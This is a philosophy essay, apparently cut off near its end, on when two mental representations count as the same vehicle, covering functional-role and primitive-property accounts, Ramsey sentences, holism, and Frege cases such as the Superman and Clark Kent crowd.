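# When two mental structures are the same representation, and whether a representation can be stored but never usable

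## Representations, their vehicles and the question of sameness

A mental representation is a state inside a mind that stands for something, such as a memory of a street, a belief about the weather or the perception of an edge. Cognitive scientists use representations to explain how a creature can act on things that are absent, past or merely possible. Philosophers have argued for decades about what representations are. Much of that argument concerns content, which is what a representation is about, or what would have to be true for it to be accurate. A less familiar part concerns the vehicle, which is the internal structure that carries the content, described without mentioning that content. Two people may each remember that Paris is in France, and one person may remember it on two different days. Philosophers disagree about how to determine whether the vehicle is the same in each case.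 They also disagree about whether a mind could store a representation that its owner would never be disposed to use.

### The basic terms

In a car's fuel gauge, an example from Hacohen (2024), the needle's position is the vehicle and the amount of fuel in the tank is the content. We can describe the needle's angle without mentioning fuel, and the needle still has an angle after the wire to the tank has come loose. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes the vehicle of a mental representation as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour, and the content as its meaning.

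The realizer is the physical state that embodies a vehicle on a particular occasion. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, mentions the letter "A" written in sand or in wax. The shape is the same both times, but the groove in the sand and the groove in the wax are different realizers. In a brain, the realizers are presumably patterns of neural activity, and two patterns that differ in many neurons might still realize the same vehicle.

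A token is a single occurrence, and a type is the kind that several tokens share. If the word "cat" appears twice on a page, the page has two tokens of one type. To "type" tokens is to sort them into kinds, and the result depends on which differences one ignores. A reader treats "cat" and "CAT" as the same word, whereas a typesetter must distinguish them. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace uses differently printed tokens of "cat" to make this point about the brain, and repeats the philosopher Nelson Goodman's warning that things are only ever similar in some respect. We can sort words by whichever respect suits us, but philosophers who think that vehicles are real hope that the mind's own workings determine which differences matter there.

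A structure's functional role consists of the causes and effects that it has, or would have, within its system. A thermostat's role in a heating system is to turn the boiler on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm. The thermostat keeps this role in a heatwave, when it does nothing for weeks, because it would still start the boiler if the temperature fell. Statements about what a structure would do inside its system if circumstances were different are functional counterfactuals.

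Finally, a disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, which may never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves a padded box. A disposition's categorical basis is the underlying state that explains it, which for the glass is the way its molecules hold together. The distinction matters because some philosophers identify mental states with dispositions and others identify them with the categorical bases.

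### Why type vehicles without mentioning content

The obvious way to sort representations is by what they mean, which Aydede calls the semantic account. If Jones and Smith both believe that snow is white, then on this account their representations are of the same type because they have the same content. The account is adequate for many purposes, but philosophers have three reasons for wanting a way to sort representations without using content.

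Many philosophers want a naturalistic theory of content, one that explains how a physical structure comes to mean something without taking meaning for granted. Rupert, in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, illustrates the difficulty with a computer model of chess. The model's symbols stand for chess pieces because its builders decided they would. Nobody did this for the brain, and nobody existed to do it when cognition first appeared. So theorists look for a relation between inner structures and the world, usually a causal or informational one, that could give those structures meaning without anyone assigning it. Suppose, very roughly, that a structure R means *dog* because dogs caused tokens of R in the past. To apply this theory, one has to know which past events were tokens of R. If the theory identifies them as the ones that meant *dog*, it is circular. The theorist needs another way to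 identify the tokens of R before asking what R means.

It does not help to say instead that a representation gets its content from its inferential links to other representations. The notion of inference already involves meaning. Aydede points out that a naturalist who takes this view has to replace inferences with causal relations among structures she has already identified in non-semantic terms. Someone who doesn't want a naturalistic theory can ignore this argument, but most philosophers in this debate do want one.

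Frege cases, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, supply a different reason. In these cases, someone represents one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. Rupert describes Mary, who knows the basics of American literature but does not know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. She agrees when someone says that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, but looks perplexed or disagrees when someone says that Samuel Clemens wrote it. On the view Rupert defends, which comes largely from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the content of Mary's thought involves only the man himself and what she takes to be true of him. Thinking that Twain wrote the book therefore has the same content as thinking that Clemens wrote it. The thoughts differ in their vehicles, because Mary has two structures that refer to the same man but have different causes and effects in her. Hearing "Mark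 Twain" activates one, and hearing "Samuel Clemens" activates the other. If we sorted her representations by content alone, we would count one where there are two, and we could not explain why she accepts one sentence but not the other.

Cases like Mary's matter for explaining how people behave. Aydede considers the generalisation that people try to bring about what they want if they believe they can. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it, yet he sought out and married Jocasta, who was his mother. Anyone who tracks only which woman his thoughts were about will find his conduct baffling.

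Frege himself held instead that the difference between Mary's two thoughts is a difference in content, because two names for one thing can express different senses, where a sense is roughly a way of conceiving of the thing. So the Twain case supports the conclusion that there are two vehicles with one content only if we already assume that content is a matter of reference. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* contains the usual argument for preferring vehicles, which is that senses are abstract things that a naturalistic psychology cannot use. A Fregean might reply by reducing senses to the causal roles of inner structures. But Aydede observes that she would then sort tokens exactly as an opponent does who sorts them by causal role and never mentions senses.

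Representations with the same type of vehicle can also have different contents, at least in thought experiments. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people drink looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth think about different liquids, though everything inside them works in the same way. Many philosophers would say they have one type of vehicle with two contents. If that is right, we can't tell whether two representations have the same content from whether they have the same type of vehicle, or vice versa.

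The remaining reason concerns what causes thinking. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, traces the idea to the invention of mechanical computers, which showed that physical items could interact because of their non-semantic properties and still respect what they mean. A vending machine, for example, accepts a coin because of its weight and diameter, and would also accept a worthless disc of the same weight and diameter. The coin's monetary value plays no causal role, although the maker has designed the machine so that it usually gives out goods of the right value. On this picture, mental processes respond to the non-semantic properties of vehicles, as the machine responds to weight and diameter. Philosophers often call these properties "syntactic", which need not imply grammar; in Fodor's phrase, which Aydede quotes, "being syntactic is a way of not being semantic". Shea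 adds that a complete causal account of the system could leave out content. He still takes content to be real, and thinks it helps explain how the system copes with its surroundings.

This picture is an assumption of a research programme, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that it doesn't match how neuroscientists work, because investigators cannot find vehicles without bringing in content. An experimenter looks for neural signals that vary with a stimulus or some aspect of behaviour, provisionally treats them as representing it, and then revises both the supposed content and vehicle as results come in. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts most of this description but not the conclusion. A researcher's guess that certain cells represent edges may lead her to the right structure, but it doesn't follow that content is part of what makes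 that structure the vehicle it is.

Egan seems to me right about this much, because how we find a thing differs from what makes it that thing. Mace and Roskies themselves allow that a finished theory might describe the neural tissue in purely causal language. But their objection does show that classifying representations without reference to their content is, for now, more a goal than a laboratory practice.

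### Three questions that are easy to run together

In discussions of the mind, people confuse three questions that are easy to tell apart when asked about a telephone number in an old notebook. The first is whether the marks represent anything or are just a doodle. The second is whether they are the same numeral as the marks in another notebook, written in another hand. The third is whether the notebook's owner believes that this is the plumber's number.

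In a 2007 book, William Ramsey pressed the question of what makes a structure a representation in the first place. Tonneau, discussing the book, separates this question from the more familiar one of how representations get their particular contents. The question is troubling because neural systems are physical systems, and a patient scientist could describe them in purely physical terms. It is also easy to answer too permissively, since loose enough talk of information or computation makes almost anything a representation. An account of sameness does not settle the question, because two identical doodles can share a shape without representing anything.

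A separate question is what makes two tokens the same vehicle, either within a single mind over time or across different minds. Rupert gives a single-mind example in which Jill meets Jack on Tuesday and says hello to him in the street on Saturday. Presumably some part of her cognitive system was active on both occasions, and its renewed activity explains why she greets Jack and none of the hundreds of other people she passes. But the neurons involved and the structure's dispositions may have changed in between, so it is not obvious what justifies calling it the same vehicle. There is not yet an answer from neuroscience. Mace notes that requiring the same number of neurons with exactly the same connections would be far too strict, since connections vary between brains and even within one brain from moment to moment. If the candidate vehicle is a pattern in time, it is also unclear whether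 to compare a neuron's individual spikes, a whole sequence of them, or the rate at which they occur.

Deciding whether vehicles are the same is even harder across different minds. Rupert discusses Aydede's example of a villain advancing on a crowd while Superman stands nearby dressed as the reporter Clark Kent. Some people beg him to fight, and others, who do not know who he is, run away. The brains and histories of those who run differ so much that they may have no vehicles in common. If so, we cannot explain their behaviour by saying that they all share one vehicle for Superman and another for Kent, and that only the Kent vehicle is active when they look at him. Rupert adopts a solution from the philosopher Susan Schneider, in which each person who runs needs only *some* pair of vehicles for the one man, which that person fails to connect, and the pairs need not match between people. To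 explain why they run, and do not merely fail to ask for help, Rupert adds that the active vehicle in each person is linked to other states with shared contents, such as being mild-mannered. If this works, psychology needs less sameness between minds than one might have expected, though it still needs sameness within each mind. Rupert concedes that if there were no determinate facts about which of a single person's vehicles are which, their supposed role in causing behaviour would become suspect.

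A further question is what makes a stored representation one of its owner's beliefs. Someone can represent beer in the fridge by hoping for it or imagining it, without believing that it is there. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, contrasts two accounts. According to representationalism, someone believes that there is beer in the fridge if she has a representation with that content stored in her mind and available for relevant reasoning. According to dispositionalism, which Schwitzgebel favours, she believes it if she is disposed to act and react as such a believer would, for example by going to the fridge when she wants a beer and being surprised if she finds none. He allows that a stored representation may underlie these dispositions, but insists that "representation is not belief". Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical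 Psychology*, combines elements of both accounts by identifying having a belief with being disposed to use an appropriate representation. Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, offers counterexamples to even the modest assumption that a believer must be disposed to rely on what she believes in her reasoning.

A philosopher can combine answers to these questions in several ways. She might classify vehicles by their functional roles and still deny that believing something requires a vehicle with matching content. She might also accept that a forgotten memory trace is a representation, and the same one its owner used as a child, but deny that the owner still believes what it represents.

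There are two main accounts of when two tokens are the same vehicle. On the functional account, they are the same if they have the same functional role, which includes what they would do as well as what they actually do. On the rival account, they are the same if they share the psychologically primitive properties that mental processes respond to directly. On this view, only a lower-level science such as neuroscience can explain how the processes respond to these properties.

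Any account that relies on dispositions also faces an objection about buried representations. It seems possible for someone to store a representation so deeply that no ordinary circumstance would lead her to use it. She would then have the representation without any disposition to use it, and it is hard to see how such dispositions could make it the representation it is, or make it a belief of hers.

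## Sameness by functional role and counterfactuals

Aydede calls the functional account of vehicles the Narrow Functional Account. On this account, tokens are the same type of vehicle exactly when their functional roles match, even if the tokens are in different people's heads. The roles are narrow because they link a token only to stimulation of the sense organs, other tokens and basic bodily movements, and not to the dogs or rivers that the token may be about. If the roles included links to dogs, sorting tokens by role would mean sorting them partly by content. The restriction also ensures that a person and his Twin Earth duplicate have the same types of vehicle.

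The best-known early version is the "syntactic theory of mind" that the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed in 1983. Stich asked when two people who speak different languages have tokens of the same inner sentence in their heads. He answered that the tokens must have the same causal profile, and he thought that psychology should then do without content altogether. According to Aydede, Stich objected to content because we decide what other people believe partly by how closely their other beliefs resemble ours, which makes our descriptions vague and a poor fit for people very unlike us. Laws about symbols sorted by causal role were supposed to avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists Hartry Field and Jerry Fodor with Stich as defenders of functional typing, which it describes as the most popular strategy among those who think the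 mind has its own inner language.

### A machine with three symbols

A toy machine shows how the account works. It has a window in which one mark shows at a time, and two buttons. When someone presses a button, the machine scans the mark and prints a new one in its place, according to this table:

| Mark in the window | After the left button | After the right button |
|---|---|---|
| circle | circle | triangle |
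| square | triangle | square |
| triangle | circle | square |

The triangles come out large or small depending on how much ink is left, but the scanner does not register size.

Suppose that nobody ever presses the right button. The machine then replaces every circle and every triangle with a circle, so if only actual causes and effects counted, circles and triangles would be tokens of the same type. But if someone pressed the right button, the machine would replace a circle with a triangle and a triangle with a square. The account therefore has to include functional counterfactuals to tell them apart.

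We can turn the idea into a swap test by exchanging one token for another, leaving everything else as it was, and asking whether any later step would change under any sequence of button presses. Replacing a large triangle with a small one changes nothing, so they are of the same type, but if a triangle replaces a circle, the next press of the right button has a different result. The test simplifies a criterion that Fodor proposed in 1994 and Aydede discusses in an appendix. It is attractive because we can apply it without first describing any symbol's role, since we only have to know whether the machine would respond to the two tokens in the same way.

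We might also want a positive description of a symbol's role that does not name the symbol, since naming it would make the definition circular. A method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey provides one. We first write the whole table as one long sentence, which says that the left button leaves a circle as a circle, the right button turns a circle into a triangle, and so on through all six entries. We then replace "circle" with *x* throughout, "square" with *y* and "triangle" with *z*. The result is not yet true or false, because the letters do not stand for anything. Putting "there are three kinds of mark, *x*, *y* and *z*, such that" in front gives a true statement about the machine, called a Ramsey sentence, which does not mention any shape.

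The last step defines the types by their places in that sentence. If T(*x*, *y*, *z*) abbreviates the long sentence with its letters, the Ramsey sentence is ∃*x*∃*y*∃*z* T(*x*, *y*, *z*), where ∃*x* means "there is an *x*". A token *t* belongs to the circle's type if and only if ∃*x*∃*y*∃*z* (T(*x*, *y*, *z*) and *t* is of kind *x*). Only circles satisfy this definition, because the left button leaves no other mark unchanged. A psychologist would do the same with the laws of thought instead of the table.

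Each definition contains the whole table. Suppose an engineer rewires the machine so that the right button turns a circle into a square. This changes only one entry, in the circle's row, but it makes T a different sentence. Since the square's definition also contains T, the square strictly speaking has a new role too, even though both entries in its own row are unchanged. Philosophers call this feature holism, and it causes most of the problems for functional typing.

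The toy machine is also symmetric. So far T has included the names of the left and right buttons. For a completely abstract description, we can replace those names with letters too, and say only that there are two buttons. A circle is then a mark that one button leaves unchanged and the other turns into a triangle, and so is a square. Because the two marks have mirror-image roles, the Ramsey sentence no longer determines which of them is *x* and which is *y*.

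The swap test separates them. If a square replaces the circle, pressing the left button produces a triangle instead of a circle. The abstract description can't separate them, but the test can, because we look at the results and can already tell a circle from a triangle. Fodor openly assumed this kind of ability, namely that we can recognise when a machine is in numerically the same state. So the swap test needs some way of identifying the results besides their role.

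We lose that help when we compare two machines. Imagine a second machine that prints stars, crosses and rings in the same pattern and has unlabelled buttons. The first machine's scanner does not recognise stars, so we cannot put a star in it to test whether a star is the same type of symbol as a circle. We can only match the two tables, and there are two equally good ways to do it. Aydede objects more generally to extending Fodor's criterion from one system to two. He argues that it only makes sense to ask whether two systems would respond alike to their tokens in every context if the systems have the same architecture, run the same program and perhaps hold the same background information. Once we assume all that, it is trivial that their symbols match.

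In a person, the sense organs and muscles act as labelled buttons, so exact mirror images may be rare in real minds. But these labels are less useful than they look, because the causal path from the eye to the symbol for horses runs through the person's other beliefs, which differ between people. Aydede quotes Fodor's observation that almost any stimulation, even a ripple in water where horses swim, can bring horses to mind in someone with suitable background knowledge.

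### One extra inference about bachelors

Aydede distinguishes two sorts of generalisation about how people think, to see what would replace the toy machine's table in a human mind. One sort is logical rules, which apply to every symbol. Someone who believes that if P then Q, and comes to believe P, will normally come to believe Q, whatever P and Q are. For example, if someone believes that if Rex is a dog then Paris is in France, the thought that Rex is a dog could lead them to the thought that Paris is in France. Because these rules can connect any symbol to any other, we cannot use them to tell which symbol is which. Likewise, a third button on the toy machine that wiped the window clean would not help anyone distinguish circles from squares.

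An account based on functional role has to use symbol-specific generalisations to tell representations apart. For example, other things being equal, anyone who comes to believe that something is a bachelor will come to believe that it is unmarried. Other generalisations lead from "assassinated" to "dead", from "cat" to "animal" and from "tiger" to "dangerous". The English words here are only labels for structures in the head, and the generalisations describe what those structures cause.

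They are especially a problem for Stich's programme. Whether a symbol for tigers leads to a symbol for danger depends on what its owner believes about tigers. A psychology that relies on generalisations about which symbols lead to which will therefore apply only to people with broadly similar beliefs. Aydede notes the irony that Stich had criticised content-based psychology for the same fault.

Suppose Jones and Smith both infer that someone is unmarried from the belief that he is a bachelor, but Jones also infers that he is neurotic. Jones's Ramsey sentence then has a clause that Smith's lacks. If every inference counts, their symbols for bachelor have different roles, so on the functional account they are of different types. This conflicts with how we would ordinarily describe the case, which is that Jones and Smith have the same idea of a bachelor and disagree about what bachelors are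 like. Because of holism, the difference also spreads to their symbols for being unmarried.

The natural reply is that the inference to "neurotic" shouldn't count, because it is an opinion about bachelors and not part of what makes something a symbol for them. But then we need a principle for deciding which inferences count. The obvious candidate is the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Fodor agreed with W. V. Quine that nobody can draw this distinction in a principled way. A functionalist about vehicles would also have to draw it without mentioning meaning.

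Aydede considers whether only the lawlike generalisations could count, meaning those that would still hold if the same people had grown up in somewhat different surroundings. The step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" may pass this test, but the step from "tiger" to "dangerous" fails because people could easily have had the concept of a tiger and thought tigers harmless. The step from "star" to "celestial object" also fails, because some ancient Greeks reportedly took the stars to be holes in the celestial spheres through which a cosmic fire shone.

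But few generalisations survive. "Cat" leads to "animal", but so does "dog". If this is the only lawlike inference from either, the two symbols have the same role, and the theory doesn't distinguish them. To give each symbol its own role, we have to bring back opinions about what cats and dogs are like, and those opinions vary from person to person. Aydede concludes that no set of generalisations is at once lawlike, widely shared and rich enough to give every symbol a unique role.

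He argues from examples and has not ruled out every possible set, so this is not a proof. People might in fact share a robust stock of beliefs about cats and tigers even though no law requires it, but Aydede mentions contrary evidence from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who found that one person's idea of a typical member of a category can change from one occasion to another. The argument also leaves room for exceptions such as the symbol for "and", though most symbols are more like "cat". Two rules pick out "and" by allowing a thinker to go from two thoughts to their conjunction and from the conjunction back to either thought.

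Aydede also argues that functional typing of vehicles faces the same problems as functional theories of meaning, on which a symbol's meaning is, at least in part, its causal or inferential role. Fodor attacked those theories for years because their holism seemed to imply that no two people ever mean the same thing. Yet he relied on functionally typed vehicles to explain Frege cases, apparently thinking that holism was a problem only for meaning. But assigning the content *water is wet* to a token by its role requires the same list of generalisations as assigning the token to a non-semantic type by its role, so neither can be done if no such list exists.

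The theorist of vehicles may even be worse off than someone who gives a functional account of meaning. The functional theorist can first identify states by what they mean, work out their causal structure, and then drop any mention of meaning. The philosopher Brian Loar proposed a procedure of this kind. Stich wanted a science that never used content, so he could not start with meaning, and it is unclear how he would identify the symbols whose causal relations he meant to study.

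I think Aydede is right that these are the same problem, but it need not matter equally for meanings and vehicles. If Jones and Smith mean different things by "bachelor", it is hard to see how they can disagree. But if only their vehicles differ, they may still be thinking about the same men and disagreeing about whether those men are neurotic. So a functionalist about vehicles can consider accepting a result that would be disastrous for a theory of meaning.

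### Keeping some of the role, or settling for similarity

Some functionalists try to avoid this result by counting only part of a symbol's role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories "molecular": they select certain canonical relations between symbols and ignore the rest. There is a good case for this with logical symbols. A review of Schneider's *The Language of Thought* (2011) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares them to chess pieces. A piece is a bishop because of the few moves the rules allow it, regardless of how players use it. If every use of "not" helped determine which symbol it was, a person who reasoned badly with it would have a different symbol from a person who reasoned well, and psychologists could not describe them as making and avoiding the same mistake. As before, the idea is hard to extend to ordinary words such as "sofa", the encyclopedia's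 example, for which nobody has a principled list of canonical relations.

In *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, Piccinini suggests a different way to count fewer of a symbol's effects. The symbol's type would depend on its "primitive computational role", meaning its effects on the system's basic components and operations. The toy machine shows why this is appealing. People could press its buttons in endlessly many sequences, but the results all follow from six entries in a table, so an investigator who knew those entries would not have to observe every sequence. Piccinini adds that people who share a basic architecture could share symbols, however much their opinions differ.

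Schneider replied by asking what the primitive role would be in a brain, since neuroscience offers no settled way to identify the relevant states in the systems responsible for general thought. Another worry arises if a system's basic operations only copy marks, store them and check whether two of them match. Each mark would copy to itself and match only itself, so all the marks would have primitive roles of the same form, and we could not tell from those roles which mark was the symbol for bachelors. This does no harm within a single system, because the marks still fail the swap test against one another. But it is a serious problem if we want to know which of Smith's symbols corresponds to a particular symbol of Jones's.

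Other functionalists might settle for similarity instead of exact sameness. Jones's and Smith's symbols for bachelors share most of their inferences, and perhaps that is enough for psychology. Aydede mentions a version of this, on which a token belongs to a type if a substantial majority of the type's generalisations cover it, but sets it aside. We classify many things by similarity in ordinary life. The proposal's first problem is that similarity, unlike sameness, is not transitive. Suppose that two symbols count as the same if they share at least eight inferences out of ten. Smith could share eight with Jones and eight with Brown, while Jones and Brown share only six. Smith's symbol would then be the same as Jones's and the same as Brown's, but Jones's and Brown's would not be the same as each other.

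It is also unclear how to count the shared inferences. To say that Jones and Smith share the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried", we must first decide that their symbols for being unmarried are the same. If that also depends on similarity, we have to compare their whole networks of symbols at once. A functionalist like Stich has a further reason to be dissatisfied, because he disliked ordinary descriptions of belief for relying on judgments of similarity. Similarity is still useful, since scientists can predict a good deal from the fact that two structures work in roughly the same way, but the account was originally meant to provide more than that.

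### Schneider's total computational role

Schneider takes the opposite approach and includes all the laws that involve a symbol in her Ramsey sentence, so she doesn't need to separate the important inferences from the unimportant ones. In *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room* (2009), she complained that the language-of-thought programme still had no plausible conception of a mental symbol. On her own theory, a symbol's type depends on its role in the algorithms of the "central system", the part of the mind that brings together information from different senses and subjects. The relevant laws are whatever algorithms a finished cognitive science discovers there.

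Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, summarise three arguments for the theory that symbols are sorted into types by their total role. The first is that the classical view of computation already sorts its basic symbols this way. The second is that mental processing would not count as symbolic without such sorting. The third is that cognitive science needs a kind defined by total role, because its explanations would otherwise be incomplete or its generalisations would have counterexamples. The first argument is persuasive for a single program. Schneider observes that programmers would find it odd to speak of two symbols in one program as having the same type but different causal roles. But this observation does not cover the difficult case of people whose programs and data differ.

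Piccinini objects that nobody could discover a total role, because this would require testing a system in every possible condition. Schneider answers that physicists also infer laws from a limited number of tests, and I think this answer is adequate. What a role is and how anyone could know it are separate questions. The more serious problem is that even a slight difference in total role puts two symbols in different types. No two people process all their thoughts identically, so it seems no two people have the same symbols.

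Schneider accepts this but argues that it doesn't undermine psychology. Some psychological laws are about content, and people can share contents without sharing symbols. Her example is the moon illusion, in which the moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. We can describe this illusion without mentioning anyone's symbols. Cognitive scientists then explain it by breaking the visual task down into smaller processes. Perhaps, then, symbols only have to function within each person.

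### The crowd and Clark Kent

In Rupert's example, some people in a crowd run from a villain, unaware that the reporter beside them is Superman. Their case is a good test of this suggestion. Schneider's principle concerns a system that has two vehicles for one thing but does not link them as standing for the same thing. If success depends on making that link, the system will, other things being equal, seem to act irrationally towards that thing. The principle does not compare one person's vehicles with another's.

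On Rupert's account, a woman who runs from an attacker in Kent's presence believes that Superman is powerful and that Kent is feeble, and each belief contains a different vehicle for the same man. Thoughts of a red cape activate the Superman vehicle, and thoughts of spectacles and the evening news activate the Kent vehicle. Seeing the reporter activates the Kent vehicle, which triggers representations of being mild-mannered and lacking confidence. Her behaviour then falls under the general rule that people who think someone is weak and timid will, if they can, run from a powerful attacker rather than ask him to fight. She may also be wishing for Superman's help, but that wish involves the other vehicle and does not control what she does.

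By the swap test, her Superman vehicle and her Kent vehicle are of different types in her, because she would have asked him for help if the first had replaced the second in her thought that he is standing over there. The test doesn't require comparing her to anyone else or deciding exactly which of her inferences help to make each vehicle what it is.

The man running beside her may have different vehicles, but his active one is also linked to states with contents such as being mild-mannered. Because this link involves content, Rupert calls his solution only "quasi-syntactic". Fodor asked whether the holism would return as a problem about which network of connected beliefs the runners must share. Rupert replied that they need to share only the beliefs that caused them to run, and that those beliefs get their contents from their relations to things in the world, not from their place in a network.

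His account also covers the people who beg Kent to fight. Each of them may have a single vehicle for the man, connected to separate representations of the names "Superman" and "Clark Kent". People must have separate representations of the names anyway, because even those who know the secret will agree that "Kent" has four letters and deny that "Superman" does. These representations also let someone keep the secret by being careful which name she uses around others.

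A harder test is Aydede's generalisation that people who believe Superman is nearby tend to feel safer. The woman who runs believes, of the man who is in fact Superman, that he is nearby, but she does not feel safer. Rupert says the generalisation is about people whose active vehicle for Superman is the one connected to capes and flying, which causes them to think that they themselves are safe. We hesitate to say that the woman believes Superman is nearby because we normally use the name "Superman" to track the effects of a vehicle that is inactive in her. The people who feel safer do not all have to share one particular vehicle.

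So the within-person proposal explains the crowd's behaviour, and Aydede's argument does not show that psychology needs shared vehicles in cases like this one. It is less clear that the proposal works everywhere. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic mentions words such as "ghost" and "soul", which arguably refer to nothing. If so, two people who fear ghosts cannot share a representation by referring to the same things, and on Schneider's theory they do not share a symbol either. But presumably they have something in common that explains why both avoid the churchyard. Rupert's version offers more here than Schneider's principle. He could say that each person has some vehicle or other connected to representations of being dead and of appearing at night, provided that both people share the contents of those representations. This would explain the behaviour, although it comes close to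 describing the ghost vehicle by a selected part of its role.

The same critic also doubts that psychologists can treat Frege cases as exceptions to laws about content, as both Fodor and Schneider suggest. Fodor and Schneider think people usually know that two representations stand for one thing when it matters to what they are doing. The critic replies that people often fail to notice important identities, as when someone adds up a bank account and is surprised by the total. Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, say the wider dispute about such cases has stalled. Rupert's explanation of the crowd can hold whether or not we call the case an exception, because it gives the vehicles a causal role either way.

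It still needs sameness inside each person, however, and total role makes even that hard to secure. During his marriage to Jocasta, Oedipus keeps learning things about her, and each new belief changes the role of his symbol for her. If the symbol's type depends on its total role, he gets a new type of symbol each time, just as the rewired toy machine acquired three new types of mark. Yet, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic remarks, he needs to remember throughout that Jocasta is his wife. The swap test cannot compare last year's symbol with this year's, because his mind has changed in the meantime and the two never occur in the same system. The critic thinks that Fodor's appeal to the symbol's physical realization might solve the problem. Rupert suggests tracing the later structure back to the earlier one by a gradual causal process. Both suggestions add something to functional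 role to explain how a person keeps the same symbol while learning more about what it stands for.

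## Sameness by psychologically primitive properties

On the functional account, each new belief Oedipus forms about Jocasta could give him a new symbol for her. The rival account avoids this by treating two tokens as the same type if they share the non-semantic property by which mental processes distinguish symbols. His beliefs about Jocasta affect which thoughts follow once a process has picked out her symbol, but they need not affect the property by which the process picks it out.

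### What a coin machine detects

A mechanical vending machine that accepts coins by their weight and diameter is a good model of this view. A gauge stops coins that are too wide and lets those that are too narrow fall through. The rest land on a cradle that tips only under the right weight. The date, the portrait and any scratches make no difference. Two coins with the same weight and diameter are therefore of the same type for the machine, even if one is used to buy crisps and the other to buy chocolate. What a coin buys depends on which button the customer presses and what is left on the shelves.

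Weight and diameter are to the machine what psychologically primitive properties would be to a mind, because only a lower-level science can explain how the machine responds to them. An engineer can explain a sale by saying that the machine registered a pound coin and the customer asked for crisps. If someone asks how it registered the coin, she has to talk about levers and gravity. By contrast, being the printed word "cat" is not psychologically primitive, because psychologists can explain how readers recognise the word from its letters and their strokes.

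A regress argument suggests that some properties must be primitive in this sense. If a process could recognise an inner symbol only by consulting another inner representation that described it, the process would have to recognise that representation too, and so on without end. At some point a process must respond without consulting a description, as the cradle tips under the coin. This argument doesn't show which properties are primitive, or whether different people's minds respond to the same ones.

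The view also assumes that the properties are non-semantic, and Figdor (2008) disputes the usual argument for that, which is that a computational process inside the head cannot respond to content that depends on the world outside. Figdor replies that this argument assumes something about neural structure that we have no good scientific reason to accept. If she is right, we could still sort vehicles by their non-semantic properties, but we could no longer claim that only these properties causally affect thinking.

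### Fodor on types and causal roles

Aydede quotes a 1989 passage in which Fodor distinguishes a vehicle's type from its causal role. Fodor wrote that a token vehicle is a particular thing in space and time with syntactic properties, semantic properties and a causal role, but that only its syntactic and semantic properties determine its type. Two tokens of one type can have different causal roles, because what a token does depends partly on "the rest of the world in which its tokening transpires". Fodor thought this was true of everything that has causes and effects. For instance, a struck match lights in air but not in a vacuum, though it is the same kind of match in both.

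Fodor's criterion depends partly on content, since he counted two tokens as different in type if they expressed different propositions. It would therefore give a person on Earth and his Twin Earth duplicate different vehicles. Anyone who wants to describe vehicles without mentioning content has to drop that clause and keep only the syntactic part. Fodor also thought that causal role mattered. He said that a person, a vehicle and a content were enough for a rough account of what distinguishes one belief from another, but that adding the vehicle's functional role would give a more precise one.

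*Atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020) attributes a similar position to several "atomists", including Fodor, who hold that most of our concepts are not built out of simpler ones. On their view, reference and syntax alone determine a concept's identity, and to have a concept is to have "a psychological primitive" with the right syntax and content. Their primitive is a simple symbol, whereas the primitive in this section is the property by which a process recognises a symbol, whether or not that symbol is simple.

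A functionalist can answer Fodor's point about surroundings because functional roles include counterfactuals. The match in the vacuum would still light if someone let the air in, so two tokens can have the same role even if they actually do different things. The point is harder to answer when the surroundings are other symbols in the same head. Jones's symbol for bachelors leads him to "neurotic" only because he believes that bachelors are neurotic. If we define the symbol's role by what it would do given his present beliefs, the role changes whenever they change. We could instead define it by what the symbol would do given any possible set of beliefs. This role would stay the same as he learned, but "sofa" would have a role of the same form, since a person with strange enough beliefs would also go from "sofa" to "neurotic". Typing symbols by their syntactic properties avoids both results,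 provided these properties do not themselves consist in causal roles.

### Whether form fixes role or role fixes form

Aydede finds that philosophers give conflicting accounts of how a symbol's syntactic form relates to its causal role. They often say that the form determines the causal role, as a coin's diameter determines whether it passes a gauge. They also often say that the causal role determines the form, and Stich equated form with causal role. But this kind of determination runs in only one direction, since passing the gauge does not give the coin its diameter. So the two claims cannot both be true in the same sense.

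Fodor seems to have made both claims at different times. In the 1989 passage he separates syntax from causal role, but under his 1994 criterion, which is the source of the swap test, tokens are the same if the machine treats them alike. Aydede suspects that Fodor had earlier confused the two ideas because he habitually talked about the "shape" of inner symbols.

The claims that form determines role and that role determines form are compatible if "form" means something different in each. In many chess sets, players move a piece diagonally because it has a notch in its head, so form, in the sense of shape, determines role. If someone loses that piece and uses a bottle top instead, the bottle top is a bishop because players move it diagonally, so role determines form in the sense of what kind of piece it is. The two claims are not circular, because having a notch and being a bishop are different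 properties.

That removes the contradiction, but a theorist still has to decide whether being a vehicle of a certain type is like having a notch or like being a bishop. Aydede leaves the matter open, since neither property is semantic and he is willing to call both syntactic. The primitive-property view fits the notch comparison better. Even so, no property is a form by itself, because the properties that matter for typing depend on the mechanism that processes the tokens. A disc that works in one country's machines, for example, drops straight through another's.

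### Clusters in a network

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) proposed a criterion that makes this dependence explicit. Typing representations as vehicles, Shea says, means grouping internal states that are "importantly alike for internal processing" (quoted in Drayson's *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*). States in the same group are different realizations of one vehicle.

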